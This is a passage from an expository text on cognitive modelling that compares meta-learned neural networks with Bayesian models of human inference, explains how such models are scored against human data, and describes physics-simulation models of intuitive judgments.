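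Training must also find the right weights. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees this, although in practice networks have often come close. Because the loss is an average, mistakes on rare inputs hardly affect it, and training puts little pressure on the network to get those inputs exactly right. In the loop with four rules, the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 would appear in that order in about one round in 31,000, so the network would have to work out its answer from what it had learned about similar sets of numbers.

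People may have a similar weakness. They reason better about probabilities when the figures are believable, and Griffiths and colleagues describe a network with only two hidden units that reproduces this pattern. The network was more accurate on the kinds of problem it had seen more often in training. A limited network can therefore make the same error repeatedly. This gives Bayesian modellers a possible explanation for the consistent biases that sampling does not explain, provided that they can establish which problems people have met most often.

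Finally, the test tasks must resemble the training tasks. If the hidden rule is "powers of two" and the training tasks never included it, the derivation does not determine what the network will do. A Bayesian model without that rule would fail. A modeller could fix this by adding the rule to the model's list, whereas the network would need more training.

### Instructions in an invented language

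In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a child who learns "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards". *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested whether meta-learning could give a network this ability, and compared the network with people on the same task.

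The participants learned an invented language whose instructions produce rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Other words act on the words around them. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Nobody explained these meanings. People saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then had to carry out 10 new instructions, some of which combined the words in longer ways. One was "wif blicket dax kiki lug", for which the answer is blue, green, red, green.

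The 25 people in the analysis gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. Random guessing would get a two-circle answer right 2.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Lake and Baroni excluded five inattentive participants and any answers that followed an unsuccessful study phase, so these figures describe people who had mastered the examples.

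The mistakes had a pattern. In 24.4% of them, people gave one circle for each word, as if every word were a colour. In 23.3% of the errors on "kiki", they kept the circles in the order of the words. In a second experiment, 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Most also used one circle per word and kept the order, and 27 of the 29 gave each instruction a different meaning.

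The network was a transformer, like most large language models, but it had only about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated language, and none used the language that people had learned. Lake and Baroni then froze its weights and gave it the 14 examples and a new instruction as one input. The network from the most systematic of ten training runs got every instruction right when they took its most probable answer. When they drew answers at random according to its probabilities, 82.4% were right.

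Lake and Baroni trained the same type of network on the 14 examples in the ordinary way, without meta-learning. It got none of the new instructions right in any of ten runs, even though they chose the point in training at which it did best on the test.

However, much of the network's resemblance to people came from the training data. Lake and Baroni paired each training question with the right answer 80% of the time, to match the participants' accuracy. For the other 20%, they chose with equal probability between giving one circle per word and applying the rules with some of the arguments possibly swapped. By the log-loss argument, a successful network should reproduce this mixture, and theirs largely did. One-circle-per-word answers made up 56.3% of its errors, close to the half that the equal odds would suggest and far from the 24.4% of people's errors.

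Lake and Baroni also scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to all the human answers. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Task with examples | Task without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Ordinary training, no meta-learning | −1,264.7 | not reported |
| Correct rules plus random slips | −538.8 | not reported |
| Meta-learning with correct answers only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
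| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Meta-learning with human-like answers | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| Meta-learning on both tasks together | −349.2 | −635.7 |

On the task with examples, most of the difference between −496.9 and −358.1 reflects the errors that Lake and Baroni added. A symbolic model with the same errors did equally well, but it started with the correct rules, which the network had to infer. The network led by a large margin on the task without examples, but for that task it had trained on other participants' answers. The experiment is strong evidence that a standard network can learn to combine new words systematically, but weaker evidence that it makes human-like errors for the same reasons people do. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang returned to the task in 2026 with a network trained first on a Bayesian model and then on human data.

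The network's performance also depended heavily on its training. On SCAN, a standard test of translating commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, meta-learning cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22% when the new element was the word "jump". When the test required longer sequences than the training data contained, the error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new task is of the same kind as the training tasks, even if the question is unlike any of the study examples. They suggest that practice may sharpen children's ability to combine words, but they do not claim that children learn from thousands of artificial grammars.

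### Giving a network a prior for language

The tasks in meta-learning can come from any source, including a Bayesian model. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) uses tasks from a Bayesian model that learns formal languages to give a network that model's biases. A formal language is a set of strings that follow some rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Like the grammar for number rules, the Bayesian model builds rules from a small set of operations and favours short rules.

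McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from this prior and used them to find good starting weights for a recurrent network. In each of 25,000 rounds, they copied the network, trained the copy on strings from one language and tested it on other strings from that language. They then used the copy's errors to adjust the original's starting weights, so that the next copy would be better at learning such languages. Unlike Lake and Baroni's network, this one still learns each new language by changing its weights.

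Researchers tested the network on 56 languages, using samples of 1 to 10,000 strings. It learned from roughly as few strings as an earlier Bayesian model. It took at most five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days. A network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many strings.

That speed made it possible to train the network on 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, a task too large for the Bayesian model. The benefit was small. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each step, was 19.66, compared with 19.75 for the network with random starting weights. The clearest gains were in sentences with repeated structures, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". On one set of sentence pairs, the advantage disappeared when McCoy and Griffiths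 left out such sentences.

To check that the network had acquired the intended biases, McCoy and Griffiths removed one operation at a time from the Bayesian model and repeated the training. Without the operation for repetition, the network learned repetitive formal languages much more slowly, as expected. For English, they had predicted that an operation for matching distant parts of a string would explain why the network was quicker to expect a repeated sentence, but removing it made little difference. They conclude that the method reliably transfers a bias to tasks like those in training, but that its effects on other tasks are harder to predict.

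Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, argue that the network has no Bayesian prior. A prior is a distribution over many hypotheses, and it continues to penalise complicated ones throughout learning. The network's starting weights are a single set of values, and once training on a new language begins, nothing in the error measure favours simple rules. McCoy and Griffiths stopped that training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. Well and colleagues continued it for 55 passes with one of the 40 published networks. They report that the network overfitted in all 56 languages, fitting its training strings better while its predictions for new strings got worse. The effect was clearest where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

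One defence is that a network that takes only a few training steps stays near its starting weights, much as a Bayesian with a strong prior stays near the initial belief. Well and colleagues reply that the proof of this equivalence applies only to linear regression under particular assumptions, and that a fixed number of passes cannot balance the prior against the evidence as Bayes' rule does.

They also criticize the test, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, a learner has to count the As and produce as many Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the network had a perfect score on the original test, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. With 100,000 training strings, that limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian model had found the rule itself, so the length of the string doesn't affect its accuracy.

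The language as sampled would produce a string with more than 38 As about once in five million strings. The results on these long strings show that the network had not learned the rule, but they reveal little about how it performs on ordinary ones. A second measure by Well and colleagues better reflects ordinary strings because it weights strings by how often they occur. On that measure, the network's error was 0.306, moderately above the best possible error of 0.273. The network therefore approximates the Bayesian model's answers in common cases, although only the Bayesian model had learned the rule.

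Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer another explanation for why the method helps. They find that meta-training gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. In their experiments, training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. That is hard to explain if the benefit comes from a prior, because a network cannot learn from one language how common different kinds of rule are. It also suggests another reading of McCoy and Griffiths' test with missing operations, which is that the network may never have developed a mechanism for repetition because its training included no repetitive languages.

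### Do large language models do the same?

Large language models learn from examples in their input even though their basic training isn't deliberately divided into small tasks. They learn to predict the next word of a text, and their error is again usually measured by the log-loss, so the derivation still applies if each document counts as a task. The hidden hypothesis is whatever determines how the document continues, such as its language, subject and format. The words so far are the study examples, and the next word is the query. On this account, a prompt with three English words and their French translations is evidence that the text is a list of translations, so after a fourth English word the model should predict its French translation.

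The argument makes Bayesian behaviour plausible in large language models but does not establish it, because every condition in the derivation is harder to check than in small networks. Researchers who train a small network on insects or number rules choose the prior, so they can calculate what the network should answer. Nobody can write down the prior behind a large language model's training text, which makes it harder to answer the complaint that a Bayesian can fit any result by choosing another prior.

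One possible test is to change the order of the examples. If the examples are independent draws from a rule, their likelihoods multiply, and their order does not affect the result. A Bayesian who knows that the draws are independent should therefore give the same answer for 60, 80, 10, 30 as for 10, 30, 60, 80. A language model that changed its answer would not be doing that calculation, but it could still be Bayesian about documents in general, because numbers in real text often come in a meaningful order. A stricter test would be to tell the model how the examples were generated, then check whether order affects its answer and how fast its confidence grows with each new example.

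Results for GPT-4, a model from 2023, show how hard such behaviour is to interpret. Bayesian modellers reported in 2024 that it was more likely to count letters correctly when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and 30 occurs over four times as often in ordinary text. A prior that favours common answers would have this effect, but so would a tendency to produce frequent words without weighing hypotheses. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the influence of frequency shrinks at the rate Bayes' rule predicts as evidence accumulates. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests suggested that GPT-4 also had trouble combining new words systematically, or at least left the question open. This is weak evidence against the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner with an unsuitable prior would also have trouble, and it may not apply to later models.

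As with McCoy and Griffiths' network, we can't tell from good answers to ordinary prompts whether a language model is approximating Bayesian inference or using other mechanisms that happen to give the same answers on familiar material.

### Should meta-learned networks replace Bayesian models?

Binz and colleagues argue that psychologists can use a meta-learned network wherever they would use a Bayesian model, because the network can approximate the same ideal solution. They give four reasons for preferring the network. It can approximate the solution when the exact calculation would take too long. It needs only sample tasks, so researchers can use it even when they can't write down a prior and a likelihood. They can make it smaller or simpler to study how a mind with limited resources might depart from the ideal. And they can build findings from neuroscience into its architecture.

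Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition*, object that the first reason counts against a method few modellers use. Most rely on sampling or other shortcuts, which have predicted human judgments well. This objection seems right in principle, but the comparison between seven days and five minutes for learning a formal language suggests that the practical difference can be large.

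Their main objection is that a meta-learned network does well when new tasks resemble its training tasks, whereas people also build new theories and revise old ones. Someone who hears that the program in the number game has started skipping every third number can revise the rule and reason from the new one. In a probabilistic program, this is a small edit. The networks in this section have no equally direct way to make such a change, and the 100% error rate of Lake and Baroni's network on longer sequences shows how badly one can fail outside its training. More varied training tasks might include practice at revising rules, so the objection applies more strongly to existing networks than to meta-learning itself.

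Ong and colleagues also see an advantage in the fact that Bayesian modellers must state the problem explicitly, because a good fit to human judgments then supports a specific claim about what people assume. In a meta-learned network, the assumptions lie in the statistics of the training tasks, so a good fit may reveal little about the problem people are solving. This difference is smaller when a researcher writes the program that generates the tasks, as McCoy and Griffiths did, because anyone can read the program. Even then, the dispute with Well and colleagues and with Goodale and colleagues shows that readers cannot assume the network learned what the program contained.

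Binz and colleagues' third reason holds up best against this criticism. Limiting the network to two hidden units explains why people do worse with unbelievable figures, without changing the ideal solution. Ong and colleagues accept that meta-learning can model part of human thought. They suggest that people might use fast, practised inference when a familiar model applies and slower, explicit reasoning when they have to construct a new one. They cite a 2024 model of how people learn visual concepts as an example of combining the approaches. It has an interpretable program at its core and uses a network to capture human responses that the program alone misses.

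## How the two kinds of model are scored against human behaviour

Any claim that a network captures human responses that a program misses depends on how researchers score the two models. Scoring takes several steps, and a different choice at almost any of them can change which model scores better.

### Setting up the comparison

Researchers first choose a task and decide which of the model's outputs corresponds to what people do. This is easy in the number game, where the model gives a probability that 52 fits and researchers compare it with the share of people who said "yes" to 52.

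Language models make it harder to choose which model output should correspond to which human behaviour. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) calls the chosen correspondence a linking hypothesis. A researcher might give the model the participants' instructions and record its answers, or calculate how improbable each word is under the model and use that as a proxy for reading time. Some researchers use the length of the text a model produces before its answer as a proxy for mental effort. A model can fit human behaviour closely under one linking hypothesis but not under another, so its score depends on the linking hypothesis as well as the model.

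Researchers should divide the human data before fitting any models. For the number game, Lake and colleagues used an earlier study's yes/no judgments on 255 sets of example numbers. They fitted their models to 178 of the sets and kept 51 for the final score. They used the other 26 to make choices during development, such as which of five training runs to report. Choosing the run with the best final score would have inflated that score through luck.

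Fitting a model means searching for the settings that make people's responses most probable. A Bayesian model may have only a few settings, such as the share of the prior given to intervals, while the network in this study had 30 million weights.

### Correlation, error and likelihood

Suppose 20 people see the example 60 and judge four other numbers. One invented model's predictions vary sharply across the four numbers, while the other's are nearly the same for all of them.

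| Number | Share of people saying "yes" | Steep model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 43 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 52 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely a model's predictions, *m*, rise and fall with people's answers, *p*. With m̄ and p̄ for the two averages, it is

*r* = Σ(*m* − m̄)(*p* − p̄) / √[Σ(*m* − m̄)² × Σ(*p* − p̄)²]

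It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, however steep. The root-mean-squared error, or RMSE, is the typical size of a miss:

RMSE = √[Σ(*m* − *p*)² / number of items]

The steep model's predictions are always on the same side of 0.5 as people's answers and four times as far from it, so its correlation is 1.00. But its predictions miss by 0.30, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, which gives an RMSE of 0.24. The flat model has a correlation of only 0.32 but a lower RMSE of 0.08, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders.

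The log-likelihood, which Lake and Baroni used to score their models, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to people's actual responses. Over these 80 responses it is −68.9 for the steep model and −55.5 for the flat one. The flat model scores better only because it avoids confident mistakes. It predicts responses to these four numbers no better than a model that gives every number a probability of 0.5, which would also score −55.5.

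Real data can produce the same conflict, where the better model depends on the measure. On the 51 held-out sets, Tenenbaum's Bayesian model had a correlation of 0.66 with people's answers, compared with 0.54 for a network that Lake and colleagues trained only on human responses. The Bayesian model's RMSE was worse, at 0.302 against 0.221, probably because its predictions were too extreme, like the steep model's. Its log-likelihood was slightly better, at −31,332.6 against −31,465.2.

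### Lapses and extra parameters

People sometimes press the wrong key. If a model gave that response a probability of zero, its log-likelihood would be minus infinity, and one slip by one participant would rule it out. Modellers therefore assume that people answer at random on some fraction of trials, the lapse rate, ε. With two possible answers, a prediction *p* becomes

(1 − ε) × *p* + ε/2

With a lapse rate of 5%, an "impossible" answer has a probability of 0.025 and costs the model 3.7 points.

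A lapse rate can also hide a fault in the model. If ε is 0.75, the steep model's predictions are exactly 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, and its log-likelihood rises to −54.4. People are very unlikely to have answered at random three-quarters of the time. The lapse rate has corrected the model's overconfidence, so it is worth checking the fitted rate as well as the score. Lake and colleagues fitted a lapse rate for every model in their comparison, which at least treated the models equally.

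Every adjustable setting lets a model fit the data a little better, including the accidents in the data. Two common scores charge for this. If *k* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* the number of responses and *L* the likelihood, then

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

and lower values are better. With one parameter for its lapse rate, the steep model has a BIC of 113.3. The flat model has no fitted parameters and a BIC of 110.9, so it is still ahead, because 80 nearly even responses contain too little evidence to justify the extra parameter. With ten times as many responses in the same proportions, the steep model would lead by 1,095.6 to 1,109.0.

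Counting parameters is a poor way to measure a neural network's flexibility, because its millions of weights do not each add the same amount. Testing on held-out data avoids this problem, because fitting the noise in one set of responses does not help a model predict another. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) recommend held-out likelihood for this reason in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*.

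Parameter counts can be misleading, as results from the number game show. When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior for each of the Bayesian model's 5,084 hypotheses, its held-out score fell slightly, to −31,419.3. When they also let the likelihoods vary freely, for a total of 518,569 parameters, the score improved to −28,736.7.

### The noise ceiling

No model could have scored better than −54.4 on the invented data, because people were split on every number. This limit, the best score that human variability allows, is called the noise ceiling. Guessing scores only about one point lower. A model's score means little unless the reader knows both the score for guessing and the noise ceiling.

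In *Controversial stimuli*, a study of image recognition, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) estimated the ceiling on a model's score in two ways. For the lower estimate, they correlated each person's answers with the average answers of everyone else, then averaged those correlations. The upper estimate is the highest average correlation with the participants that any single set of predictions could reach. A model that scores below the lower estimate is missing something that people have in common. Modellers can also use a flexible network's score to estimate how much is predictable and to look for gaps in a more readable model.

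Reaching the ceiling is less impressive if the score uses group averages. If half the players settle on "even numbers" and the other half on "multiples of 10", half of them will say "yes" to 52. A model that gives the two rules equal probability will match this average exactly, even though every player settled on one rule. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to look at each player's answers to several numbers together.

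### Easy and hard held-out data

"Held-out" covers tests of very different difficulty. The table goes from the easiest to the hardest.

| What the researcher holds out | Example from the number game | What could score well without explaining people's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| New trials | More answers from the same player | A record of that player's habits |
| New people | Other players' answers to the same questions | A table of average answers |
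| New items | 20, 50 and 90 as examples, after fitting on 60, 80, 10 and 30 | Copying the answers to similar questions |
| New concepts | Powers of two, if no fitted set followed that rule | A bias that happens to match people's on this rule |
| New experiments | Learning an invented word from pictures | Very little, if the tasks differ enough |

The order is approximate, since a new experiment that closely copies an old one may be easier than a strange new item. Lake and colleagues' 51 held-out sets fall between new items and new concepts, because a held-out set could have shared a rule with a set used for fitting.

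Networks gain most from the easier tests, where a large set of past responses is nearly enough to do well. Golan and colleagues point out that on the harder tests, the ability to approximate any function does not help by itself. The model has to generalize as people do, so its inductive bias has to resemble theirs.

### Predicting choices and generating them

A model can score well even on held-out data without representing how the task works. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%. The payoff rates swap without warning, and the person eventually notices and switches. If the person repeats the previous choice 90 times in 100, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time, although it uses no information about payoffs.

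Now take a model that always gives a probability of 0.9 to a repeat. Its average loss per choice is

−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.33

Guessing would give 0.69. The model has halved the loss without using any information about which choices paid off.

The model's weakness shows when it does the task alone. It starts with a random option, repeats it for ten choices on average, then switches at random, and it behaves the same way before and after the swap. It collects a reward on half of its choices, the same as it would by tossing a coin. Palminteri and colleagues compare such a model to the forecast that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. The forecast is often right, but it could not simulate a week of weather without being told what happened each day.

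A model's predictive performance is how well it forecasts a person's next response from the earlier ones, and its generative performance is how human-like its behaviour is when it does the whole task by itself. A model can do better than another on the first measure and still fail on the second. In one simulation, a learner tracked rewards with some random error, and two simple models were fitted to its choices. One model repeated its last choice with a fixed probability, while the other tended to stay after a reward and switch after a failure. The repetition model had the better likelihood, but when it ran alone it could not adjust at all after the more rewarded option swapped.

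Simulation can also reveal why one model fits better than another. In an experiment that Palminteri and colleagues describe, people saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two categories they came from. In one model, the randomness in people's answers came from errors in the final choice, and in the other, from errors in weighing each pattern. Each model had one parameter for this randomness, so neither was more flexible. In simulations, the first model's choices were equally variable however many patterns there were, while the second's became steadily more variable as the number of patterns grew. People's choices also became more variable with more patterns, which ruled out the first model regardless of how it compared with other models.

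The result of this kind of test depends on which effect the researcher looks for. In another of Palminteri and colleagues' examples, a standard reward-learning model followed the swap but missed a dependence between successive choices, while a model based on past choices captured the dependence but missed the swap. The second model had the better likelihood, but a researcher interested in how people respond to rewards would still have good reason to reject it.

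Having a model run alone is also a harsh test, because one odd choice changes everything the model receives afterwards. A model needs to pass this test if it is meant to explain people's choices or stand in for participants, but not if it is meant only to forecast a person's next choice. Palminteri and colleagues found that as many as 82% of the modelling studies they surveyed reported no simulations. The distinction between predicting and generating choices has become more pressing with language models trained on human choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found that one such model, Centaur, predicted choices well but generated them much less convincingly.

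### Unfair comparisons

One model may have information that the other lacks. Suppose half the players repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half 50%. A model with one setting for everybody would do best with 70%, for an average loss of 0.61. A model that could identify each player's type from earlier choices would get 0.51. It would look like the better model of learning, even though its advantage came only from identifying the type of player.

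Namazova and colleagues followed the standard procedure for language models to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, but they acknowledge that it has a problem of this kind. The language model's input contains all of a person's earlier choices and their outcomes. Traditional models can use that history too, but researchers usually fit the models' settings to each person separately and test them on that person's remaining trials. In this comparison, the traditional models had to predict people they had never been fitted to.

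Training data can also bias a comparison. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, trained on some participants' guesses before predicting those of others. A language model's training text may even include a classic experiment and its results.

Bayesian models can have an unfair advantage too. Tenenbaum's handpicked hypotheses give his model a head start that a general-purpose network lacks.

Comparisons are more informative when researchers fit both models to the same responses, give them the same information at the test, and include a crude baseline such as the repetition model. An uneven comparison can still help someone who only wants the best forecast, but it becomes misleading when a researcher treats the better score as evidence about how people think.

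### Finding cases where the models disagree

Before running an experiment, researchers can use model recovery to check whether their scoring method would identify the right model. They simulate responses from the first model, fit both models to those responses, and see whether the first scores better. Then they repeat the process with responses from the second. Model recovery would probably fail for Tenenbaum's model and the network that imitates it, because their predictions are almost identical.

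How easily two models can be told apart depends largely on the choice of questions. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, the other gives it 0.58, and the first is correct. Each response adds only 0.0008 points to the first model's lead on average, so it would take about 3,600 responses to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.10, two responses would normally be enough.

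Golan and colleagues built images to make networks disagree. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until, for example, one network classified the image as a 7 and not a 3, while another classified it as a 3 and not a 7. Whatever people see in such an image, at least one of the networks must fail to match their judgement. In the first experiment, 30 people viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary images of handwritten digits, and rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present.

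Many of the images looked like noise to people, even though two networks had confidently classified them as different digits. The network that best predicted people's ratings estimates how probable an image is under each digit and compares the results, which resembles the use of likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Networks trained only to label images did worse overall but better predicted people's answers to the ordinary digits. No network reached even the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. In a second experiment, with small photographs of objects and animals, the best model overall was again not the best on ordinary pictures.

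The overall ranking therefore depends on the mixture of images, and 88% of the images in the first experiment were included because models disagreed about them. This mixture is useful for finding out which network generalizes like a person, but it would give a poor estimate of how often a network will agree with people about everyday handwriting. Golan and colleagues accept that researchers will always need natural images as well.

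### Severe tests and shared benchmarks

Engineers mostly score a network on whether it gets the right answers. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) warned cognitive scientists against adopting such methods blindly, because machine learning has different goals from cognitive science.

In an example from Golan and colleagues, people tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to separate pets from wild animals by the traces the cameras leave in the pictures. It would agree with people about almost every photograph without having learned anything about animals. A network that relied on the animals' appearance might make more mistakes and still be much closer to how people tell them apart.

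Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that the main evidence for networks as models of human vision can hide how they perform in individual experimental conditions. They criticize Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks that rates networks on how well they predict behaviour and brain activity in people and monkeys. One of its studies compared photographs with line drawings of objects, among other things, to find out how much recognition depends on shape. Brain-Score averages over these conditions, so a network's rating doesn't show whether it handles drawings as people do. Shah and colleagues make the same point about language models, which may fit well on average but fail on the contrast an experiment was designed to test.

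Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature at a time and see whether people and networks respond alike. In a companion article, *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023), they draw on the philosophy of severe testing. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, states its minimum requirement, which is that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding flaws in it. By this standard, the repetition model's low loss is poor evidence that the model describes how people learn from rewards, because a model that ignored rewards could score well too.

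Mayo describes an experiment from this work in which people and networks were taught to classify objects by how their parts were arranged, such as one part being above another. Both did well at first. When the experimenters kept the parts but swapped their positions, people changed their classification and the networks did not. The networks could have got the earlier answers right from the parts alone, so their agreement with people did not show that they had learned the arrangement.

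DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, some of whom developed Brain-Score, reply in *Let's move forward* (2023) that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives, and that modelling one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. They prefer to keep adding new comparisons to a shared public set. In *Comprehensive assessment methods are key to progress in deep learning* (2023), Spratling agrees with Bowers and colleagues that both the tests and the models are deficient, but proposes more comprehensive assessment as the remedy.

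If a shared benchmark's tests are public and everyone has to report all of them, modellers can't show only the tasks on which their models succeed, which is a long-standing complaint about Bayesian work. Critics can be selective too, by picking the one experiment that a network fails. But averaging over more tests does not answer Bowers and colleagues' objection. To answer it, a shared benchmark would have to report the effect of each experimental change separately, which it could do.

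In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers mentions a recent Brain-Score competition that invited researchers to build tests that make models fail. He adds that reviewers and editors still favour papers that report similarities between networks and people, though he bases this largely on his own papers being rejected.

The complaint about missing alternatives matters to someone who needs a forecast now, because a flawed model may still be the best one available. But it is a weak defence of the claim that a network sees as people do. If a change reverses people's answers but doesn't affect the network's, that claim is wrong for that task, whether or not anyone has a better model.

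## Judgments about physical events and other people's minds

Most people can tell at a glance that a stack of dishes is about to topple, without consciously calculating anything. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that the mind contains something like a video game's physics engine, a program that moves objects in very short time steps using approximate rules for gravity, friction and collisions. Their model, like the tug-of-war model, is a probabilistic program. It makes a judgment by simulating scenes and counting the outcomes.

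### Simulating a tower of blocks

To judge whether a tower will fall, the model goes through three steps:

1. It takes the position, shape and mass of every block and shifts each block by a small random amount, because a person looking at the tower can't tell exactly where the blocks are.
2. It adds a slight random force, about as strong as a light tap, and lets the engine run.
3. It repeats this with new random shifts and forces, then averages the share of blocks that fell.

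If 0, 6, 8, 0 and 6 blocks of a ten-block tower fell in five runs, the answer would be 0.4, the average fraction of blocks that fell. This average approximates the posterior predictive, where each hypothesis is a scene that could have produced the picture.

In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall. The model's answers correlated at 0.92 with their average ratings. Without the random shifts and forces, the engine gives the correct answer every time, but its correlation with people was only 0.64, because people were right only 66% of the time. One tower stood, but so precariously that almost any slightly shifted copy would fall. People rated it among the least stable, as the model with random shifts predicted.

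Battaglia and colleagues then changed the question, the blocks and the surroundings. In each case they compared the full model with a version that ignored something relevant.

| Judgment | Full model | Simplified model | What the simplified model ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Differences in weight |
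| Which way, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.78 | 0.41 | Differences in weight |
| Which colour falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |
| The same, with the direction of the bump shown | 0.86 | 0.64 | Obstacles on the table |

In the hardest test, ten people saw red and yellow blocks on a table, imagined a bump strong enough to knock at least one block to the floor, and judged which colour was more likely to fall. The model needed no training on bumped tables. Battaglia and colleagues kept the same engine and the same amount of uncertainty about positions, increased the imagined force to match the bumps in the practice trials, and counted red and yellow blocks on the floor instead of fallen blocks in a tower. A network trained only to label towers as stable or unstable would have no output for this question.

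In some trials an arrow showed where the bump would come from. Leaving the arrow out of the model lowered its correlation with people's judgments only from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance. Better evidence that people used the arrow comes from pairs of pictures that differed only in the arrow. Within those pairs, changes in the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with changes in people's judgments.

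People's judgments of the same tower varied between viewings about as much as the model's would if it ran three to seven simulations per judgment. An estimate of the probability of a 50% likely event is typically off by 22 percentage points with five simulations and by 5 with 100. A few simulations therefore give only a rough estimate, but that is often enough to tell a stable tower from an unstable one.

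Battaglia and colleagues also tested whether people might skip simulation and judge by visible features, such as the height of the tower. In every experiment, combinations of such features predicted people's judgments less well than the simulation model did. That rules out the features they tried, but a network trained on many scenes could find better ones. The simulation model also had the advantage in these experiments of starting from the blocks' true positions, with noise added, instead of working them out from a picture. Any later comparison has to take this into account.

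### When two events seem likelier than one

Researchers can test whether people judge probabilities by counting simulations. Suppose a ball lands on the grass in 4 of 10 simulations. Those 4 include every simulation in which another ball hits it and it then lands on the grass, so there can't be more than 4 of these. Someone who counts simulations should therefore never, on average, rate the two events together as more likely than one of them alone. People often make this error, called the conjunction fallacy, when they judge descriptions of other people, but some theorists expected physical reasoning to be free of it.

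Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found the conjunction fallacy in judgments about physical events too. Sixty people watched short clips in which a pink sphere dropped towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards it. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. On average, people gave a 37.4% chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. When they saw the same scenes again, they gave a 44.7% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would end up on the grass. Random error from drawing only a few samples cannot explain a consistent difference in one direction, just as it cannot explain the neglect of base rates.

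People might have misread the longer question as "if the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is the grass?" A second experiment therefore tested 180 people with three wordings, one of which asked how likely it was that "both will happen". The difference was 7.2 points overall, with no sign that the wording mattered. A third experiment used new scenes and found differences of 10.1 points for two balls flying towards a bucket, 3.7 for a ball that might bounce off a board into a tube, and 4.8 for a motionless tower containing a block of unknown weight. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that only some new arrangements produced the error.

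Defenders of simulation reply that people may simulate only part of a scene. When the question mentions only the sphere, some people may leave out the cannonball. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, turned this idea into a model. Let *h* be the probability that the cannonball hits the sphere, *a* the probability of landing on the grass after a hit, and *b* the probability of landing there without one. If people include the unmentioned cannonball with probability *s*, then

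P(grass) = *s* × [*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*] + (1 − *s*) × *b*

P(hit and grass) = *h* × *a*

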